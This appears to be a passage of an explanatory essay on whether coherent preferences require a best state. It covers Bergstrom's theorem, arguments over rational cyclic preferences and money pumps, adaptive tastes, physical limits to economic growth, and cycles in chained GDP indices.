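Compactness alone does not guarantee a best option. Suppose Ruth's jug holds a litre, and if she fills it to the brim she spills it all. She can choose any amount in [0, 1], and she prefers more to less below the brim, but the full litre is the worst choice. So there is again no best option. Upper semicontinuity rules out such sudden drops. Preferences are upper semicontinuous if, whenever Ruth prefers y to x, she also prefers y to every state close enough to x. Her preferences here violate this condition, because she prefers half a litre to a full jug but not to one that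 is almost full.

Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of acyclic relations on compact sets*, proved that a person with acyclic preferences has a best state if the states form a compact set and her preferences are upper semicontinuous. The result follows from the argument for finite sets of states.

Suppose Ruth has no best state. Then for every state x there is some y that she prefers to x, and by semicontinuity she also prefers y to every state in a small open region around x. Together these regions cover the whole set. Compactness, in its general definition, means that whenever open regions cover a set, finitely many of them cover it. So there is a finite list of y's that, for every state, includes at least one Ruth prefers to it. The y's are themselves states, so for each y on the list, she prefers another y on the list to it. By the finite argument, her preferences among the y's contain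 a cycle.

The original argument therefore also applies to some infinite sets. Someone who holds that goods are unlimited and preferences coherent needs more than an infinite set of states. The set must also fail to be compact, or the person's preferences must drop suddenly somewhere. The argument doesn't apply to Ruth's whole numbers of years because only the states from 1 to n are worse than n + 1, so no finite list of states includes, for every n, a state better than n.

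The example of the lucky number 8 shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) note that Bergstrom and Walker both proved results of this kind, and that Alcantud later found necessary and sufficient conditions.

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether their preferences are upper semicontinuous. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) considers convex preferences, under which a blend of two bundles is never worse than both. Under some technical conditions, if a convex preference explains a person's choices on finitely many occasions, an upper semicontinuous utility function explains them too.

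### Wanting more on a limited budget

Economists often assume that consumers always want more, a property they call non-satiation, and that each consumer picks the best bundle she can afford. These assumptions are compatible because money limits what she can buy. Suppose Ruth has 60 to spend on cheese at 3 a kilo and wine at 6 a bottle, and she ranks bundles by multiplying the kilos of cheese by the bottles of wine.

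| Cheese (kilos) | Wine (bottles) | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 60 | 48 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| 12 | 4 | 60 | 48 |
| 11 | 5 | 63 | 55 |

The best bundle she can afford is 10 kilos and 5 bottles. She would rather have 11 kilos and 5 bottles, but that costs too much. No bundle is best overall, because adding more of both goods improves any bundle.

In the general case Fishburn describes, every good has a price above zero, so the affordable bundles form a compact set. A consumer who always prefers more then has a best affordable bundle if her preferences are complete and transitive and she regards no bundle as infinitely better than another. This bundle costs her whole income, because she could use any money left over to buy more. If wine were free, she could have any amount of it, and no affordable bundle would be best.

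Non-satiation is an assumption about people's tastes, and coherence doesn't require it. Barnett (1973), in *The Effects of Consumer Bliss on Welfare Economics*, discusses consumers with a bliss point, a bundle so good that they want no more of anything. A consumer who can afford that bundle buys it and leaves the rest of her income unspent, so a rise in income makes no difference to her. Barnett holds that a perfectly rational consumer can have a bliss point, and doubts that every person in the United States would still want more if given half of the nation's wealth.

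Economists have other reasons for assuming non-satiation. Kenneth Arrow argued that even if consumers can be satiated, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Barnett rejects this, using an example from David Gale. Mr. A owns all of the only good but wants just part of it, while Mr. B has nothing and always wants more. Mr. B has nothing to offer in trade, so Mr. A consumes what he wants and throws the rest away. Giving the surplus to Mr. B would make him better off without making Mr. A worse off.

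In Barnett's diagram, satisfaction falls steadily with distance from the bliss point. If a consumer with such preferences can't afford her bliss point, she spends her whole income, just as an insatiable consumer would. Ordinary spending is therefore weak evidence that people's wants have no limit.

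## The view that cyclic preferences are acceptable or only apparent

If there are finitely many possible states and Ruth would want something better in every one, her preferences must contain a cycle. The usual conclusion is that a coherent person must have some possible state in which they would want nothing better. Ruth could also reply that her cycle is rational, or that it only looks like a cycle because someone has misdescribed her preferences.

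### Cycles from weighing several things at once

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some cycles are rational. His main example is a man choosing lunch. Fred plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2. Then he remembers that he can get spaghetti for $4, and since the extra $2 hardly matters to him, he prefers the spaghetti. For another $2 he can have saltimbocca, which he likes much better than spaghetti, so he prefers that. But saltimbocca costs $4 more than pizza, and that difference does matter to Fred, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

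Baumann scores each comparison by adding the difference in taste to the difference in price.

| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti rather than pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca rather than spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza rather than saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The two taste differences of 0.3 add up to 0.6, but the differences in money don't add up in the same way. Each $2 difference counts for 0.001, while the $4 difference counts for 0.799. If Fred counted $4 as twice $2, saving it would be worth only 0.002, and he would prefer the saltimbocca to the pizza by 0.598.

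This is different from the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. That idea gives every amount of money its own utility, so the gap between $2 and $6 must equal the gap between $2 and $4 plus the gap between $4 and $6. If every option has its own number, the differences around any cycle add up to zero. Fred's add up to 0.797. His scores are for pairs of meals, and no single meal has a score of its own.

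Baumann accepts this consequence. He argues that we can judge how desirable an option is only by comparing it with another, so Fred can't do what a critic might suggest, which is to work out what each meal is worth to him on its own, taste and price together, and then rank the results. Baumann still thinks people's preferences should be transitive if they care about a single criterion, or about several criteria whose differences all add up, as differences in taste do for Fred. Kurt cares only about taste, and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. He is irrational on this view, because nothing explains his cycle.

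The weak point is how much more $4 matters to Fred than $2, which in Baumann's figures is 799 times as much. The cycle doesn't need so large a difference, but with these tastes $2 must count for less than 0.3 and $4 for more than 0.6, so $4 must matter more than twice as much as $2. It is believable that people shop this way, but the weighting is harder to defend as a considered judgment about what $4 is worth, since someone who spends $2 twice has spent $4.

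Cycles can also arise without any such jump. Edward repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is choosing among three flats.

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

Suppose someone choosing between three flats prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Each time, the flat she prefers is better on two of the three criteria. Majority voting can produce cycles in the same way, with voters in place of criteria. If she gave each flat points for size, view and commute and added them up, the cycle would disappear, so a defender of the cycle has to deny that each flat has a total value that doesn't depend on what it is compared with.

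Baumann accepts cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. Good options are better than neutral ones, and neutral ones are better than bad ones, so a cycle containing both good and bad options would at some point rank a worse kind of option above a better kind. If Ruth is miserable in the city and happy in the other three houses, her preferences may cycle among those three, but they must not lead back to the city.

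He also admits that cycles conflict with an attractive rule about gambles, a problem Fishburn had raised. Suppose a roll of a die determines Fred's lunch, and he can choose between two vouchers.

| Die shows | Voucher 1 | Voucher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti |
| 3 or 4 | Spaghetti | Pizza |
| 5 or 6 | Pizza | Saltimbocca |

However the die lands, Fred prefers the meal on voucher 1. Yet each voucher gives him the same three meals with the same chances. Baumann concludes that the rule of choosing the option that is better in every case needs changing for people like Fred, but he does not say what should replace it.

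### Small steps to a worse state

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a longer cycle. A patient wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. In Edward's retelling, the patient gets £10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, up to 1,000. But the last setting is agony, and he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with £10 million.

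The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. Baumann gives another example, using the cups of coffee that differ by a single grain of sugar. If the drinker receives a cent for each extra grain, she strictly prefers the sweeter cup every time, but she would refuse a cup with 10,000 grains even for $100.

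There is a simple argument that the self-torturer has made a mistake. Suppose each setting has its own value in comfort. He thinks the comfort he loses between 0 and 1,000 outweighs £10 million. That loss is the sum of a thousand small losses, and the £10 million is the sum of a thousand payments. So the loss must outweigh the payment on at least one step. He can't feel which step it is, but he is wrong to think every step is worth taking.

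The self-torturer might answer that a loss he can't feel is no loss. Gustafsson replies with an example of three cups containing one, two and three lumps of sugar. Suppose a drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. Then she can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, because only one of them tastes different from the third. In the same way, two settings that feel alike side by side can differ in how they compare with another setting. To keep his cyclic preferences, the self-torturer has to deny that each setting has a value of its own, as Baumann denies it of Fred's meals.

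The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels use series in which each step brings a small loss in one respect and a large gain in another to argue for cycles. In the version Baumann describes, we start with a hangnail that hurts for a very long time. We then replace it with a pain that is slightly more intense but far shorter, which seems an improvement. After many such replacements, we end with three days of severe torture, which seems worse than the hangnail. If there are 40 steps and each halves the duration, the hangnail lasts about nine billion years.

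Baumann prefers his own argument because it needs only three options and does not depend on how the intensity of pain trades off against its duration. He also objects that Temkin lets the relevant criteria vary from pair to pair, so a critic can say that failures of transitivity are unsurprising. The examples are also weak because nobody has a reliable sense of how bad nine billion years of a hangnail would be. But Temkin and Rachels argue for a bolder conclusion, that "better than" itself can be cyclic, whereas Baumann claims only that a rational person's preferences can be.

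Whether cyclic preferences make sense depends partly on what preference is like. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If three sticks could each be longer than the next in a circle, we would no longer know what it meant to measure them. Paul Anand instead compared preference with matches between sports teams, where wins can form a circle because a weak team may have the right players to beat the strongest. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, recounts this exchange and concludes that there is no single true theory of rationality to settle it. He thinks transitivity is a useful simplification in some models and misleading in others. That is sensible advice for someone building a model, but it leaves open whether Ruth is making a mistake.

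### What the money pump assumes

The money pump is the main argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. In its simple form, it works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose Ruth owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She knows that a dealer will offer her C for A, then B for C, then A− (A with slightly less money) for B. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so taking B would leave her with A−, and she prefers C to that. She therefore swaps A for C and stops, having paid nothing.

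*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a money pump that works even if Ruth looks ahead, because the dealer repeats the offers she refuses. But it works only if Ruth trusts herself to choose sensibly even after she has done something foolish. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes this requirement with a different series of offers. Ruth again starts with A, and the trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

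| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C, since she would accept the third offer | Accept |
| First: A− for A | A− | B, since she would accept the second offer | Accept |

So she pays at the first offer to keep a house that was already hers. The argument only has to assume that she trusts herself to choose sensibly later if her earlier choices were sensible. Suppose refusing the first offer were sensible. She would then still trust herself at the second offer, see that refusing B leads at best to C, and take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B when she could have had A−, which she prefers, so refusing is not sensible.

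Gustafsson also weakens the assumption that there is always some price small enough for Ruth to pay. If she cares only about things that come in whole units, the smallest possible price may be too high. The dealer can then charge her a small chance of losing one unit, which sometimes makes him a profit and never loses him anything. He thinks it doesn't matter that Ruth will probably never meet such a dealer, because whether she is rational can't depend on her luck.

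Gustafsson has not found a way to do without the assumption that only the future matters. In his money pumps, what it is rational for Ruth to choose depends only on what she can still get, so having refused earlier offers is no reason to refuse another. Without this assumption, she could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and keep A without paying. Gustafsson objects that when the third offer comes, she prefers C to A, and this preference already reflects everything she cares about. If she says that she also cares about sticking to her plan, or about not being a dealer's victim, he replies that it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake, and that the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost once she has lost it.

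Others think it is reasonable to judge a series of choices as a whole. Andreou (2023), in *Choosing Well*, holds that rational people can have disorderly preferences and that rationality can accommodate them. In her treatment, the self-torturer also sorts the settings into rough categories, such as good and terrible, and must not end up in a lower category than he could have reached. This sometimes requires him to refuse a step he prefers to take.

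Thoma (2024) argues in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that preferences can do this without the categories. She uses a rule from the theory of tournaments. One option beats another if Ruth prefers it, and covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. A covers A− because A beats A−, and both beat B and lose to C. The rule forbids any series of choices that ends in a covered option, so Ruth must not end up with A−, but A, B and C are all acceptable. For the self-torturer, a low setting with a fair amount of money covers the settings at which he is in agony.

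Gustafsson would say that a rational person can't refuse a trade she prefers. Thoma has a good answer, which is that a person with cyclic preferences can't avoid acting against some of them. If Ruth had to choose among A, B and C all at once, she would prefer something else whatever she picked. It is odd to blame her for refusing a trade when the refusal saves her money. But a person who follows Thoma's rule also stops trading. She settles in one of the houses while still preferring another, instead of moving endlessly to a house she prefers, as the original puzzle suggested.

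Baumann objects that the money-pump argument proves too much, since similar pumps work against people whose indifference is not transitive, and many philosophers see nothing wrong with intransitive indifference. The objection doesn't trouble Gustafsson, who thinks that such people are irrational too.

Finally, all these pumps hold Ruth's preferences fixed while she trades. Gustafsson argues that if she has to change them to escape, something was wrong with the old ones. That is fair if she changes them to save money. But if living in a new house changes her tastes, his argument is irrelevant and the pumps don't apply to her.

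### Redescribing the cycle away

Some apparent cycles vanish once we describe the options properly. In an example from John Broome that Gustafsson discusses, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. But he thinks staying at home is cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, and not if it was Rome. "Staying at home" therefore covers two different states. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice, so his preferences contain no cycle.

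However, this works for every cycle, even the one in Kurt's preferences among fruit. Baumann applies it to Fred by treating "pizza compared with spaghetti" and "pizza compared with saltimbocca" as different options. The three meals become six options, and each of Fred's preferences concerns a separate pair of them. He then can't have a cycle, but transitivity no longer constrains his preferences either. If he prefers saltimbocca to spaghetti and spaghetti to pizza, nothing follows about saltimbocca and pizza, because the spaghetti in one comparison is not the same option as the spaghetti in the other.

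So if people may redescribe their options however they like, transitivity rules out nothing. Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The man may reasonably care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, but it is not reasonable for him to care merely that the alternative was Rome. He could still have a genuine cycle if he preferred home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice. Transitivity rules out this cycle, but applying it requires a judgment about what people may reasonably care about.

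### Preferences over histories

Suppose Ruth likes moving house. She spends a year by the sea, a year by the lake and a year in the village, then returns to the sea and starts again, gladly paying the removal firm every time. She may prefer a history of regular moves to any history in which she stays put. That preference contains no cycle, though a dealer watching her would think her preferences were cyclic. Her fees buy her the moves she wants, even though she ends up where she started.

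To test this description, suppose everything in her life is settled except where she will spend next July. If she prefers the lake to the sea, the village to the lake and the sea to the village for that month, then her preferences over three whole histories form a cycle. Her love of variety can't explain the cycle, because the rest of her life is the same in all three. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences over histories, and a dealer in July bookings could make money from her.

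Histories also change the counting in the finite argument. If Ruth lives in one of three houses each year, 10 years have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories, and a life of 80 years has about 1.5 × 10³⁸. Both numbers are finite, so she must have either a best history or a cycle in her preferences. But if time never ends, even two houses give infinitely many histories.

For example, suppose she can either never move or choose history n, in which she spends n years in the village and then lives by the sea forever. She enjoys looking forward to the sea so much that she always prefers to wait another year, but she thinks never moving would be worst. So she prefers history 2 to history 1, history 3 to history 2, and so on. These histories form an ascending sequence with no cycle and no best history, although she only ever lives in two houses. Giving history n a utility of n, and never moving a utility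 of −1, represents her preferences.

Only a rather special preference produces this result. If Ruth just wanted as many years by the sea as possible, going there at once and staying forever would be best. More generally, say that two histories are close if they match for many years before they diverge. With finitely many states, the set of all unending histories is compact, so Bergstrom's theorem applies, and a person with acyclic preferences has a best history among them unless her preferences drop suddenly somewhere. Ruth's do drop, because longer and longer waits come ever closer to never moving, which she ranks last. Someone who discounts later years enough that the distant future as a whole counts for almost nothing has no such drop.

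Ruth's memory would also be limited. If she can be in only finitely many states, she can't have a different memory for every possible length of wait. Two very long waits could leave her in the same state by the sea, and she couldn't tell from her life there which one she had been through. To prefer one to the other, she would have to care about the length of the wait for its own sake.

### Tastes that adapt to what one has

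Ruth might also keep moving because each house changes her tastes. Von Weizsäcker studies improvement sequences, in which a person leaves each state for one she prefers, judging by the tastes she formed in the state she is leaving. He shows when such a sequence can't lead back to where it started.

His central condition is that tastes are adaptive, so that once Ruth has made a move she wanted, she doesn't want to go back. (If she was indifferent to the move, she must like the new state at least as much as the old one once she is used to it.) Even with adaptive tastes, she may want to leave the state she is in. Tastes that never change are also adaptive, because she ranks the two states the same way before and after the move.

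The numbers in this small example are how much Ruth likes each house, given the one she is used to.

| House she is used to | City | Village | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Village | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Lake | 1 | 5 | 9 |

She starts in the city and would refuse to move straight to the lake, which she likes less than the city. But she welcomes a move to the village. Once she is used to the village, she welcomes a move to the lake, and once she is used to the lake, she wants to stay.

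Further moves of this kind can't bring her back to the city. The highest number in each column is in the row for that same house, so she likes every house best when she is used to it. Her liking for the house she is settled in rises with every move, from 4 to 6 to 9, because the new house already looks better than the old one and getting used to it never makes it look worse. A number that always rises can't return to its starting value. Von Weizsäcker gives this short proof for cases in which such numbers exist. None exist for the circle of three baskets described earlier, although the tastes in it are adaptive, because the number would have to rise from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

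His general theorem does without these numbers and concerns bundles of goods in continuously varying amounts. It requires three things besides adaptive tastes:

- Preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in the bundles or in the person's tastes doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- Whatever her tastes, she prefers a bundle with more of every good.
- Preferences are regular. Draw a curve through all the bundles that she likes exactly as much as a given bundle, and draw another for the same bundle after her tastes have changed. The two curves must either coincide or meet only at that bundle.

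With more than two goods, regularity includes a further condition on how her comparisons fit together. Von Weizsäcker proved a version of the result for two goods in 1971, and later recalled that many theorists thought it could not be extended to more (von Weizsäcker 2005).

If tastes are not adaptive, two houses are enough for a cycle. Suppose that Ruth has one house by the sea and another by a lake, and that she always comes to prefer the one she isn't living in. At any one time her preferences are coherent and one of the houses is best. Yet she moves back and forth forever, and welcomes every move.

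Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, shows that when tastes depend on experience and prices are adjusting, rational choices can also follow a cycle or never settle into a pattern. He suggests this may explain addictive binges. His result need not conflict with von Weizsäcker's theorem, because a person may switch to a bundle she likes less when her favourite goods become too expensive, and such a switch is not an improvement.

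Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people prefer a history of successive improvements to one in which they stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. But he assumes this only of people who expect never to return to where they started. Ruth moves back and forth between the sea and the lake and knows she will return, so his assumption gives her no reason to think that all her moving is better than staying by the sea.

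## Whether prosperity can grow without end in a finite world

If the number of possible states is finite, Ruth must have either a best state or a cycle. Economic growth can make it hard to believe that the number is finite. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) points out that output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably stable rate since about 1830. If it could keep growing forever, people might never run out of better states. Whether they would run out depends partly on physics and partly on what the growth figures measure.

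### Hanson's calculation

In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that growth at familiar rates cannot last another ten thousand years. If the world economy kept doubling roughly every 15 years, it would double about 667 times in 10,000 years, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. But our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

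The economy now supports about 10¹⁰ people. If it were 10²⁰⁰ times larger, it could support 10²¹⁰ people at today's living standard, or 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom. Slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would have to support 10²⁹⁵⁰ people per atom.

Hanson thinks it physically impossible to get so many worthwhile lives out of an atom. The alternative is that fewer people live far better, so he asks how good a life would be at 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence level. He imagines someone at subsistence whose utility is the square root of her income, so that four times the income gives her twice the utility. She can either take today's average income, 20 times subsistence, for certain, or roll a number of ten-sided dice. If every die comes up 1, she gets 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. Otherwise she stays at subsistence, with a utility of 1.

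| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average income for certain | √20 | 4.5 |
| Roll 69 dice | 10⁻⁶⁹ × 10⁷⁰ + 1 | 11 |
| Roll 70 dice | 10⁻⁷⁰ × 10⁷⁰ + 1 | 2 |

So she would give up the certain improvement to roll 69 dice. If her utility were the fourth root of her income, which would make her more cautious, she would still roll 34 (Hanson puts the number at 35). He finds this unbelievable, because no experience seems enjoyable enough for people to prefer such a tiny chance of it to a certain big improvement.

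The number of dice she would roll depends heavily on the shape of her utility function. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her income, so that every tenfold rise adds 1. Today's average income then has a utility of 1.3, and the enormous income has a utility of 140. She would roll two dice, because a hundredth of 140 is 1.4, which is more than 1.3, but she would not roll three. That choice is believable, even though the enormous income is the same as before.

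Hanson's test therefore gives a reason to think that human utility is bounded, or at least rises much more slowly than a square root. It doesn't show that incomes can't rise by a factor of 10¹⁴⁰. Even with bounded utility, Ruth could prefer more to less at every level of income.

### Value in a simulation

Hanson made his calculation in reply to another economist, Bryan Caplan. On Econlib (2009), Caplan had asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever inside simulations. He argued that economics is about value rather than matter, so a shortage of atoms need not stop people from having everything they want if they accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. He added that the simulation wouldn't need to be accurate at the microscopic level, since few people would care.

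Caplan responded to the calculation with a second post, in which he imagined a universe containing one person and a very good virtual-reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks happen. If this person is as happy with virtual reality as with the real thing, Caplan asked, why not say that his living standard is infinitely higher than ours?

Hanson answered by asking what the man would give up to play god in the machine. Suppose he starts with a living standard like ours. If playing god were infinitely better than ordinary life, he should stake half his income on any chance of it, however small. He should also agree to live on half his income for most of his life in return for any time in the machine, however short. Hanson doubts that he would accept these offers.

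This is a good answer to the word "infinitely", but Caplan's example has another problem. A man whose every wish comes true may have nothing left to wish for, in which case he has reached a best state and his living standard has stopped growing. If he keeps thinking of something better, the machine must keep producing new experiences, but it is a physical object with limited memory. Rolf Andreassen, a reader of Caplan's first post, pointed out that simulations need matter and energy, and that the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient they can be.

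Endless granted wishes might not add up to infinite utility. Another reader, Jordan Amdahl, supposed that the man satisfies his most important wishes first, so each adds less than the one before. If the first adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total never reaches 2. He always gains something from the next wish, but all the wishes after the tenth together add less than 1/500 as much as the first.

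### Counting value per atom

Holden Karnofsky gives a version of Hanson's argument in *This Can't Go On*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. That is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode and then hit its limits, or end in collapse.

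Some readers thought this obviously right. Others thought that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material, and he answers them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Like Hanson, he argues from gambles. If a single experience were worth 10⁷¹ times today's world economy, a one-in-10⁷¹ chance of having it would be worth as much as the whole economy. *This Can Go On, Pt. 2* replies that if our intuitions rule out large long-run growth, we should distrust the intuitions. It defends a "simmer" scenario, in which growth slows over the coming millennia but remains significant. The reply has some force, since nobody has practice in judging chances of one in 10⁷¹, but distrust of an argument against growth is not a reason to expect growth.

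The figure of 3 × 10⁷⁰ is a ratio between two sizes of economy, so it is the same in every currency. This answers the common complaint that comparing money with atoms makes no sense because we could make the economy look any size by measuring it in cents or yen.

A better objection is that value depends on how atoms are arranged, so we can learn little from an average per atom. A violin that weighs half a kilo and sells for $10 million is worth $20 a milligram. Nobody could tell from the price of wood that this was possible, or from the $20 figure how much a violin could be worth.

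Matter can also be arranged in far more ways than there are atoms. A row of 667 on-off switches has more than 10²⁰⁰ arrangements. If each doubling of the economy required only one new state that people preferred to the last, a very small amount of matter would provide enough states for Hanson's 10,000 years. But it seems impossible that the last of these states could be so much better than the first that people would gamble for it as his figures require. The atom argument is therefore a persuasive reason to expect a limit on the size of improvements, but it provides very little evidence of a limit on their number.

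### How many states physics allows

Physicists generally believe that a region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, which limits the number of states it can have. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a region that can hold at most n bits has at most 2ⁿ distinguishable states. In 1981, Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on information proportional to the radius of a spherical region multiplied by the energy inside it. Another limit, the covariant entropy bound, is proportional to the area of the region's surface.

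Sandberg and Manheim use the covariant bound to estimate that a cubic centimetre can hold at most about 10⁶⁶ bits. They multiply this by the volume of the Milky Way, which they take to be about 10⁶⁸ cubic centimetres, to get 10¹³⁴ bits and therefore 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴ states. This is too high, because the bound grows with surface area, not volume. Applying it to the whole galaxy as a sphere 100,000 light years across gives a limit of about 4 × 10¹¹¹ bits. Their own calculation from Bekenstein's limit gives an even lower figure, 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. The lower figures don't weaken their argument, which only requires the number to be finite.

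Quantum theory allows infinitely many blends of a finite number of distinguishable states, but the set of blends is compact. Bergstrom's theorem therefore implies that Ruth still has a best state if her preferences are acyclic and never drop suddenly.

People could reach more states by spreading out through space, but they can't travel faster than light, so the amount of matter within their reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of an expansion, the volume within reach grows eightfold, while an economy growing at 2% a year would grow about 400-million-fold.

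Sandberg and Manheim show that even absurdly generous assumptions give a low long-run rate of return. Suppose all the mass of the Milky Way became human bodies, about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, and each person produced a googol dollars' worth of goods a year for 100,000 years. The return on everything humanity could invest today would still be only about 0.3% a year.

Cubic growth is slow, but it would never end if people could keep reaching new matter forever. It seems they can't, because the universe's expansion is accelerating and anything now more than about 14.5 billion light years away is permanently out of reach. Current theories also predict that protons will eventually decay and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles. Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could think forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled.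 Sandberg and Manheim reply that this is impossible because a universe whose expansion is accelerating never cools below a certain temperature.

The physics behind these limits could be wrong, as many successful theories have been. Sandberg and Manheim admit they can't refute this objection, but they doubt that new physics would remove the limits, because relativity and quantum mechanics both ruled out things that classical mechanics had allowed. This is a reasonable ground for thinking that the number of states is finite, but it doesn't prove it.

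The philosopher Toby Ord made three replies to Hanson in the comments on the 2009 post.

- The claim that a region has finitely many distinguishable states is a conjecture. Ord thought that most people who knew about it considered it probably true.
- Even if it is true, it doesn't tell us how high the limit on value is. Any finite set of finite numbers has a largest member, but we may not know how large it is, or how fast it rises as the region gets bigger.
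- Some arrangement of matter within a region might have infinite value.

The second reply is the strongest objection to Hanson's argument. A mind with a million times the computing power of a human brain might be far more than a million times better off. Nobody knows, and the limits on information don't settle the question, because they restrict only the number of possible states, not how good each one can be. The argument about cycles, however, only requires that the number of states be finite.

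Ord's third reply would make the total value infinite without making improvement endless, since an infinitely valuable arrangement could itself be the best state.

### How a growth index can go round in a circle

The growth rates that Hanson and Karnofsky project into the future come from statistics on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. To separate growth in output from changes in prices, statistical agencies value the output of two neighbouring years at the same prices. Horii explains that they calculate these growth rates first, then multiply them together to get the level of real GDP, which economists call a chained index. Three years of 10% growth take the index from 1 to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331.

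Chaining has an odd consequence. Suppose an economy consists only of Ruth, who spends her whole annual income of 110 on renting one of three houses.

| Year | Rent by the sea | Rent by the lake | Rent in the village | Ruth's house | Growth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 121 | 100 | Sea | – | 1.000 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 121 | Lake | 10% | 1.100 |
| 3 | 121 | 100 | 110 | Village | 10% | 1.210 |
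| 4 | 110 | 121 | 100 | Sea | 10% | 1.331 |

In year 2 Ruth rents the lake house for 110, when the sea house would have cost 100. Output has grown by 10% at that year's rents. It has also grown by 10% at year 1 rents, when the lake house cost 121 and the sea house 110. Each of her next two moves adds another 10%. By year 4 she is back by the sea with the same income and rents as in year 1, yet the index has risen by a third.

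If the agency valued all four years at the rents of year 1, the index would go from 1 to 1.1, then to 0.91 and back to 1. An index with fixed prices always returns to its starting value when the quantities do. Agencies chain their indices because old prices become useless as goods change. Smartphones, for example, had no price in 1990.

Ruth's choices in this example form a cycle. In year 2 she could have stayed by the sea and saved 10, but she chose the lake. In year 3 she could have stayed by the lake and saved 10, but she chose the village. In year 4 she chose the sea over the village in the same way. Either her preferences are cyclic or her tastes changed as she moved.

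This can't happen to a single consumer with fixed, acyclic preferences if the agency uses the later year's prices for each comparison and she always prefers to have money left over. When the index rises, she could have bought last year's bundle again with money to spare but chose the new one, so she strictly prefers the new one. If the index rises every year, she prefers each bundle to the one before, and because her preferences are acyclic, she can't return to the bundle she started with. The strong axiom of revealed preference is the rule that a person's choices never form such a cycle.

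Measuring output at the earlier year's prices gives no such guarantee. Suppose Ruth again ranks bundles of cheese and wine by multiplying the two amounts, and has 8 to spend. When cheese costs 4 and wine costs 1, she buys 1 kilo and 4 bottles. When the prices swap, she buys 4 kilos and 1 bottle. She likes the two bundles equally, since both score 4. But the new bundle would have cost 17 at the old prices, so output seems to have more than doubled. When the prices swap back, it seems to more than double again. At the later year's prices, output seems to fall by more than half each time. American statisticians use a geometric average of the two measures, which here shows no change. The average doesn't help with the three houses, where both measures show growth of 10%.

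Similar loops can arise when prices and incomes change smoothly instead of once a year. Jerison and Jerison, in *Real income growth and revealed preference inconsistency*, show that if a consumer's smooth demand violates the strong axiom, real income can rise continuously while prices and income follow a path back to their starting values. The largest possible rise on such a loop depends partly on how widely prices vary.

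The mathematician Jean Ville proposed a condition that rules out smooth cycles. In *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, Hurwicz and Richter (1979) prove that it is equivalent to a symmetry in demand. Roughly, a small rise in the price of wine must affect purchases of cheese as much as a small rise in the price of cheese affects purchases of wine, once we compensate the consumer for the higher prices. Together with other axioms, this symmetry lets economists construct a utility function from records of spending. The symmetry alone isn't enough, because a consumer can satisfy Ville's condition and still choose one bundle over another, then reverse the choice the next time, even though both were affordable each time.

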